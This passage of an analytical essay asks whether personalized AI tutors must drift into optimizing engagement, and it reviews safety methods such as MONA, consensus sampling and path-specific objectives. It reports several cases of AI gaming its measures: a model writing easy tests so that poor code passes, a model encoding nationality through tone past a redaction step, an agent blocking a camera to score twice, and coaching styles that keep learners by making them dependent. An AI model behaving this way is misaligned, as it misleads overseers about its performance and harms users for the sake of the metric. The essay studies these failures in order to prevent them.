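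As long as the correct account is among those kept, which is very likely if the cutoff is low enough, no probability in that column is higher than the human coaches' own. Anything capped at 1/q times this imitator's probabilities is therefore also capped at 1/q times the coaches', so the quantilizer's guarantee applies to them again.

The system also asks people for help less often over time. The paper draws on an earlier result showing that the cubes of the probability of asking at each step add up to a finite total, even over unlimited time. The probability can therefore exceed a given level, such as 10%, only a limited number of times. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic model, so the researchers could not test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

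Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a more general reason for optimism. Their system asks a mentor for help whenever a situation is too unlike those it has seen. They prove that both its total shortfall compared with the mentor and its number of questions grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes can't be undone. The guarantee requires the system to judge which situations are similar, and it weakens quickly as the number of features to compare grows. With n features, the bound on the shortfall grows as time to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For ten features the power is about 0.95, so the bound on the average shortfall per session shrinks very slowly.

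Another approach makes the score cautious and leaves the imitator unchanged. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar replies. A KL limit improved the results considerably with an ordinary reward model, but made them worse with the cautious one because it excluded good behavior. This is an argument against limits only if the score measures what matters. A cautious estimate of whether the nurse will return tomorrow doesn't measure whether the message that brings her back will hurt her.

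*Consensus sampling*, a cautious method proposed in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), is already practical enough to run. It compares the probabilities that several models give the same output. In the strictest form of the method, the company would train several imitators and pick one at random to write a draft. It would then send the draft with a probability equal to the lowest probability any imitator gives it, divided by the average across the imitators. After R rejected drafts, the system declines to answer. For every prompt, the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times that of the safest imitator, however "unsafe" is defined. Because this limit applies to each prompt, it doesn't allow a higher risk for some users to be offset by a lower risk for others.

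If the three accounts in the table were three imitators, R = 1 would reproduce the last column, with no answer 30% of the time. With R = 2, the system would decline 9% of the time, and every reply, including harmful ones, would be 1.3 times as likely as with R = 1. The system would decline more often on whole messages, because even harmless models rarely give similar probabilities to the same wording. If the overlap were 1% instead of 70%, it would decline 98% of the time at R = 2. The method also fails if all the imitators make the same wrong guess about the nurse. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by detecting models that are unsafe for a particular task and excluding them from the vote.

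Kalai and colleagues warn that their bounds apply to one prompt at a time and don't cover harm to society or harm that arises over several interactions. With R = 2 at each of 20 replies, the cap for the whole session would again be 2^20, or about a million.

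## The argument that personalization must become outcome optimization

A limit on selection protects learners only for as long as the company keeps to it. A pessimist could argue that no company will, and that an AI serving enough different people ends up optimizing their outcomes even if it began as a faithful imitator. The argument has four premises:

1. Recordings of practitioners don't settle what a new user needs.
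2. Only results can settle it.
3. Developers who can measure results will use them.
4. Using results repeatedly, over a growing set of behaviors, is optimization in the sense that matters for safety.

If all four were true of every company, the study coach could not have stayed an imitator. But one company that personalized well without optimizing outcomes would refute the "must", even if most others did what the pessimist expects.

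### What recordings and users' choices can settle

The recordings don't determine how coaches would work with the nurse returning to statistics, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem implies that more recordings will always leave other gaps. Even a perfect prediction of how coaches would work with her would only reproduce their guess about what would help her.

But an experienced coach wouldn't know the nurse's best style at first either. She would find it by trying different styles and adjusting, and a model can learn to copy this process from transcripts of whole courses. Suppose a good coach can narrow the eight styles to two within a week, including the right one. A model that copies her and then picks between the two at random gives the nurse a 60% chance of mastering the material, compared with 45% for a style picked at random from all eight and 80% for the right one. The model closes 15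 points of the 35-point gap without being trained on outcomes.

How much copying practitioners recovers in practice depends on how well they adapt. The clinicians who failed to predict which patients would get worse adapted poorly, and in the first month of Google's PEARL trial, only the bandit did better than random messages; the expert-designed matching did not. Both findings support the pessimist's view. But PEARL's outcome could be measured within a day, whereas the company learns whether the nurse has mastered statistics only after her course is over, so it can use that result only to coach later learners.

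The claim that only results can settle what a learner needs also has two meanings. "Results" may mean this learner's wrong answers and missed days, to which the coach responds by a fixed rule. In that sense the claim is close to true, but it does not show that personalization must become outcome optimization, because a system that imitates how coaches adapt already responds this way. "Results" may also mean records used to change the rule itself. The argument requires this second meaning, but the claim is then much less certain, since good coaches may already have a good rule.

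The nurse could also choose her own coaching style from a menu. If she picks a pleasant style over one that would teach her more, she will still get a style that human coaches use, and her mistake will affect only her.

Her choice becomes a result again once the company learns from it. Software that remembers she picked Socratic questions and starts with them tomorrow is only doing as she asked. But if the company uses her pick to set the default for other learners or to train its next coach, the pick becomes a rating. Repeated retraining on such picks can amount to maximizing reward, as it did for Ferbach and colleagues' image generators. A practical test is whether one learner's choice ever changes what another learner gets.

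### Approval in place of measured results

The company already has a record of which users came back, and comparing two versions takes little work once the software exists. A rival has the same kind of data. These are good reasons to expect developers to use results, unless they can get long-term guidance some other way.

*MONA*, the proposal to combine myopic training with an overseer's approval, offers one. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action a in situation s that maximizes

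r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

MONA instead maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Later rewards have dropped out of the formula. An action that prepares a trick for later therefore earns nothing for the trick, unless the overseer likes the look of the action itself.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared the two methods on three tasks. Each step earned the same reward under both methods, so the only difference was whether earlier steps also got credit for later rewards.

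- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. The reward checked that the tests were correct but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests and poor code that passed them. The MONA-trained model earned less measured reward but did better on held-out tests.
- **Judging loans.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The model with ordinary training learned to convey it through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. Changing the nationality on an application hurt its performance but made no difference to the MONA-trained model.
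- **Pushing blocks.** In a small grid game, an agent had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the block go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and scored twice. The MONA agent didn't.

Another loan experiment is the most relevant to the study coach. A frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and its score replaced the overseer's judgment as the approval. Training still looked only one step ahead, but the model being trained went back to conveying nationality through tone. Approval protects people only if it depends on whether a step looks sensible before its results are known. If the head coach rated replies after seeing which ones had brought learners back, her approval would train the study coach to raise the return rate.

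In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the released data for a neural-network version of the grid game. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behavior, which is closer to what a company could afford. In the best run the agent still never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath had trained it for about 1,500 steps instead of roughly a million, so it had probably learned very little, and an agent that seldom finishes the task has few chances to cheat. Whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful remains open.

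For a study coach, approval still relies on an overseer who knows what the nurse needs, and measured results were attractive because that is hard to know. The DeepMind researchers designed the method for much more capable AI. They don't recommend it for current systems, because it can reduce performance and they think developers can still detect and patch today's reward hacking. Developers therefore have an alternative to measured results but little immediate reason to adopt it.

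### Leaving out effects that run through the learner

A developer could also keep using results but give no credit for some of the ways of producing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to manipulate. A learner's confidence that she can study alone is a plausible example. The developer picks a default behavior, estimates how the delicate part would have developed under it, and scores every action as if it had developed that way:

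score(a) = U(a, Z₀)

Here U is the total reward and Z₀ is the delicate part as it would have been under the default.

Suppose half of learners return to the default coach. Version A raises this to 58%. Clearer summaries account for 1 point of the gain, and suggesting to learners that they can't manage alone accounts for the other 7. Version B raises the return rate to 54% through better examples and leaves learners' confidence unchanged. A wins an ordinary A/B test, but if confidence is held at its default level, B wins with 54% to A's 51%.

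Farquhar and colleagues first tried this on an agent whose task was to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent shoves the person into a river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent scores the short route as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by shoving and goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short route. A study coach built like this would have no incentive to undermine a learner's confidence, but it might still take advantage of a learner who already lacked confidence.

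Farquhar and colleagues also reran the news recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate but allowing the recommender to build loyalty. Interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' proposed remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end. Removing an incentive is enough only if undirected side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability* and admit that it seems hard to prove.

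The study coach company would also struggle to calculate the score. Its A/B test shows that version A gained 8 points, but not that 7 of them came from lost confidence. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't separate such effects over more than one step without further assumptions. The company would first have to identify confidence as something to protect, and then it would need a trustworthy model of how learners' confidence changes.

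This method challenges the last premise, since optimization that can't use the most dangerous routes may no longer be optimization in the sense that matters for safety. Even if the method worked, it would not contradict the prediction that developers will use results, because it is a way of using them.

### Stopping after one trial

The last premise describes how companies already develop products. OpenAI reported that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and that they often combined many minor adjustments it had first tested separately. Every update can introduce behavior that nobody has tried before.

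A company could stop after one trial of the eight styles and freeze the questionnaire built from it. Learners would still get different coaching, but no style could become more than eight times as common as it is among human coaches. Repeating the trial every year wouldn't raise that limit, as long as the company kept the same eight styles and left the imitator behind each one unchanged. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of models in which players copy each other, calls imitation "non-innovative" because it can't introduce a strategy that nobody is using. Selection from a fixed menu can't introduce a new style either. Repetition becomes dangerous mainly when the menu grows or when the software starts selecting among individual messages.

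The frozen questionnaire is a counterexample to the claim that personalization *must* become open-ended optimization. The pessimist can reply that the questionnaire is hard to keep frozen. The syllabus changes, the underlying language model goes out of date, and the questionnaire fits each new group of learners a little less well. Each repair gives designers a chance to run another test, and a designer who has thought of a better style will want to include it.

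### When nobody intends it

Personalization may become outcome optimization even without deliberate testing. Suppose many small firms sell study coaches and none runs experiments, but now and then a designer copies the style of a rival that is keeping more of its learners.

In the economics article *Why imitate, and if so, how?*, Schlag (1998) worked out the best way to copy others with very little information. People repeatedly choose among the same actions, whose payoffs are uncertain. Between choices, each person sees what one other person just did and earned, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for a rule that raises expected payoffs regardless of the odds behind each action. The best such rule is never to copy someone who did worse, and to copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

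To see how this rule affects the whole group, suppose a share p of the firms use a warm style that keeps a fraction a of learners for a month, and the rest use a plain style that keeps a smaller fraction b. Because these payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the probability of copying can equal their difference, a − b.

1. In each round, a share p × (1 − p) of all firms use the plain style and happen to look at a firm with the warm one.
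2. Each of them switches with probability a − b. No firm switches the other way.
3. The warm style's share therefore grows by p × (1 − p) × (a − b).
4. The average payoff is m = p × a + (1 − p) × b, so (1 − p) × (a − b) equals a − m.

The new share is then

p + p × (a − m)

This is a form of the *replicator equation*, which ecologists use to describe how successful types spread through a population. A style spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. When payoffs vary by chance, some firms switch to a worse style, but in a large group the net movement still follows the difference in expected payoffs.

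Suppose the warm style keeps 80% of learners by making them feel that they can't manage alone, and the plain style keeps 70%. If a tenth of firms start with the warm style, 10.9% have it after one round of copying, just over half after 23 rounds, and 90% after about 44, though no firm measured dependence or decided to cause it. Each round multiplies a style's share by 1 + a − m, where a is the fraction of learners the style keeps and m is the average across all firms. Retraining on successful sessions has a similar effect, multiplying the share by a/m.

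Firms don't have to compare a rival's results with their own. In *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024), each individual copies a randomly chosen member of the group with a probability equal to that member's payoff, and the group again follows the replicator equation. Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single training process when they copied the best-performing systems.

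### Where the analogy with markets fails

Real designers don't copy in proportion to success, and the rule they use can change the result. Schlag's 1996 working paper shows that copying anyone who does better can spread the worse option. Suppose one style always keeps 30% of learners, while another keeps all of them 40% of the time and none otherwise. The erratic style keeps more learners on average but loses most comparisons, so in a large group the steady style eventually takes over. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) also finds that copying rules that aren't linear in the payoff difference don't lead to the replicator equation. Such copying still selects by results, but it may not spread the style that retains the most learners on average.

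Firms are also hard to copy. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on markets and machine learning, points out that corporations vary and undergo selection but can't replicate themselves, so a new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent succeed. Bankruptcy also provides only one bit of feedback on billions of decisions. This is a serious objection to treating a whole market as an optimizer. It applies less to software, which, as the essay also notes, people can copy indefinitely without loss. A company can copy its own software exactly, while a rival can study a coaching app's tone during a free trial but can't copy the private data behind it.

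Manipulation that works on only a few people would also spread slowly if firms copied one another. *Context-based Imitation and the Evolution of Behavioral Rules* (2023) models people who face several kinds of situation, and proportional imitation favors the rule with the best expected result across all of them. If a manipulative habit raises retention by 30 percentage points among 2% of learners and doesn't affect the others, it adds 0.6 points overall. If a tenth of firms had the habit at the start, it would take more than 360 rounds of copying to reach half. Training on individual sessions finds such habits much faster, as it did with Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots.

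Selection does not always eliminate those who don't optimize. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) shows that players who always choose the best reply to the previous round do not necessarily drive out players with an inferior strategy. A company that never changes its questionnaire might therefore survive among rivals that test constantly.

Finally, the equation works the same way for any payoff. If schools bought study coaches based on exam results, copying would spread the styles that teach well. Copying spreads dependence only if dependence keeps products on the market.

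### What developers have said and done

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and prioritizes whether people leave having done what they came for. But the company also pays attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly" as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, which is the same proxy the study coach uses. OpenAI published the policy in August 2025, about three months after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update and two months before its memo on raising the number of daily users.

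OpenAI also expects people whom ChatGPT helps to want more from it and to subscribe. This is plausible for a general assistant, since a satisfied user usually has another task. It is less plausible for a study coach, because a learner who has mastered statistics can cancel her subscription, while one who believes she can't study alone keeps paying. Advertising would add a reason to lengthen each session. A company paid according to exam results would have neither problem, but it would have to wait months to be paid.

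The evidence on what happens inside companies is thinner, and most of it concerns OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 recruits for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because people who are already struggling may use it more. Safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports that some users had been badly affected.

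The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the same investigation, says that OpenAI optimized the chatbot specifically to raise interaction rates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting on the tests supports the narrower claim that return visits were among the results the company used to choose between versions.

Meta names engagement as the goal more directly in its 2026 account of its character chatbots. Together, these cases support the prediction that developers of large consumer products will use the results they can measure. The cases are weaker evidence about a small company selling to schools, or about clinical researchers such as Therabot's team.

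The law restricts some of the harm that such selection can cause. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. Because the ban includes effects, it could apply to a harmful style that spread without anyone planning it, but it is less clear whether a technique that nobody designed can count as "purposefully" manipulative. The harm from a coach that made learners somewhat dependent might also be too small to count as significant.

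California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires them to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law does not prohibit a company from choosing between two versions of a coach based on how many learners come back.
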